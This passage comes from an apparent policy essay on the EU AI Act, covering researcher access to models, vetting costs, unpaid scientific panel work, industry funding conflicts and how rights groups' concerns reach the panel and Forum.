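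An equivalent scheme for AI could give vetted researchers a version of the model that stays the same throughout a study, an account that the company can't close because of approved tests, and totals from the company's usage and incident records. A team could then check whether Heron's monitoring works as well in Romanian as in English, which the company may never have tested. The provider could afford to pay for the computing, which would come to about $510,000 a year if twenty teams each made 300 long hacking runs, at about $25,500 per team.

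The best objection to a researcher access scheme is that access to a model is riskier than access to platform data. Platform data mostly shows what has already happened, but a model without its safeguards can help someone carry out an attack. A careless researcher, or a criminal posing as one, could do serious harm. The scheme should therefore start with the public version of each model. Only approved specialists with secure facilities should test whether models can help with biological weapons or work with versions that have fewer safeguards.

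Vetting also takes time. If 100 teams applied each year and each application took two days to vet, the work would occupy one official for most of the year. Under the DSA, national authorities do the vetting. The AI Office could share the work with the Joint Research Centre.

A legal right like the DSA's would require an amendment to the Act. In the meantime, guidance could define an "adequate" number of evaluators and require each provider to report how many applied, how many it accepted and why it refused the rest. If a company rejected 40 of 42 applicants for "security reasons", the Office could ask it to explain what the security concerns were.

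### Secrecy, unpaid work and industry money

Serving on the panel can conflict with an academic career. Members are not allowed to reveal confidential information they learn through the panel, and universities mostly reward publication. A researcher who spends three months on a provider's documents might have nothing to publish afterwards. The Office could help by agreeing with the researcher at the start of each task which methods and general findings can be published later.

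Members also do some of their most important work for free. The Commission reimburses travel and pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks that the Office requests, but the rules provide no pay for alerts that members prepare on their own initiative. If three members each spent ten days on an alert about Heron and the other 57 each spent two hours reading it, the unpaid work would total about 44 working days. The members who can most easily afford to do this are employed by well-funded organisations, so the lack of pay also affects which risks get attention.

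Paying for every draft alert could encourage weak ones. The Commission could instead pay for a fixed number of days once a third of the members agree that a concern deserves a closer look, and pay the same whether or not an alert follows. The Commission may not need to amend the regulation to do this, because the Office could issue a standing request to investigate any concern that reaches the one-third threshold.

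Industry money is harder to deal with. AI companies fund university research and give researchers free use of their models. On the panel's declaration form, applicants declare grants and non-monetary support given to them or their research organisation. A researcher whose laboratory depends on free computing from one company has a reason to avoid studying that company's models, even if the support wouldn't change the researcher's conclusions.

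Banning everyone with such support would exclude many of the best laboratories. A researcher with support from one of five providers can still assess the other four, as long as the Office knows about the support. Public computing grants would reduce researchers' dependence on providers. €1 million a year would pay for 40 grants of €25,000, each roughly enough for the 300 hacking runs above. For urgent questions about a particular model, the Office should probably spend the money on its own testers instead. Grants are better for questions that nobody at the Office has thought to ask.

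### Whose concerns get heard

Technical safety specialists have a more powerful channel than rights organisations. The scientific panel can require a decision from the Office within two weeks, while the Forum, through which most rights groups are formally heard, mostly has to wait to be asked. Disability groups and trade unions have no seat on the panel, though its members include legal scholars such as Michèle Finck and Céline Castets-Renard, and the ethicist Judith Simon. The panel's first projects largely follow the Code's four specified risks, and "socio-technical" risks share a heading with manipulation.

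Rights groups are also a minority within the Forum. ECNL counts 36 of the 174 members as representatives of registered non-profits, about a fifth, and treats them as the public-interest seats. The count is only a rough guide, since an industry association can also register as a non-profit and some academics work on rights. The Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and universities count as non-commercial.

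A lack of money and contacts makes the imbalance worse. The April letter describes uncertain funding and says that taking part often requires contacts in Brussels and knowledge of how EU institutions work. Groups that represent the people most affected by AI often have neither. The Commission could pay small organisations for written evidence on a particular model, though groups that depend on its money may become reluctant to criticise it. Multi-year grants from a separate body would reduce that risk.

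The Forum's members could also be allowed to raise concerns with the panel. For example, any ten of them could submit evidence about a named model, and the panel would have to reply within 30 days. The panel could try this without new legislation, because it can already hold public hearings to gather evidence, and any three of its members can ask the chair for one.

The objection is that companies hold many of the Forum's seats and could use referrals to attack competitors, or that rights groups would refer problems that have little to do with frontier models. The panel could reject, with a one-paragraph reply, any referral that doesn't explain why the harm is specific to advanced capabilities. Some serious harms would fail that test, such as fake nudes made with older image models. In those cases, the panel should name the authority that can deal with them.
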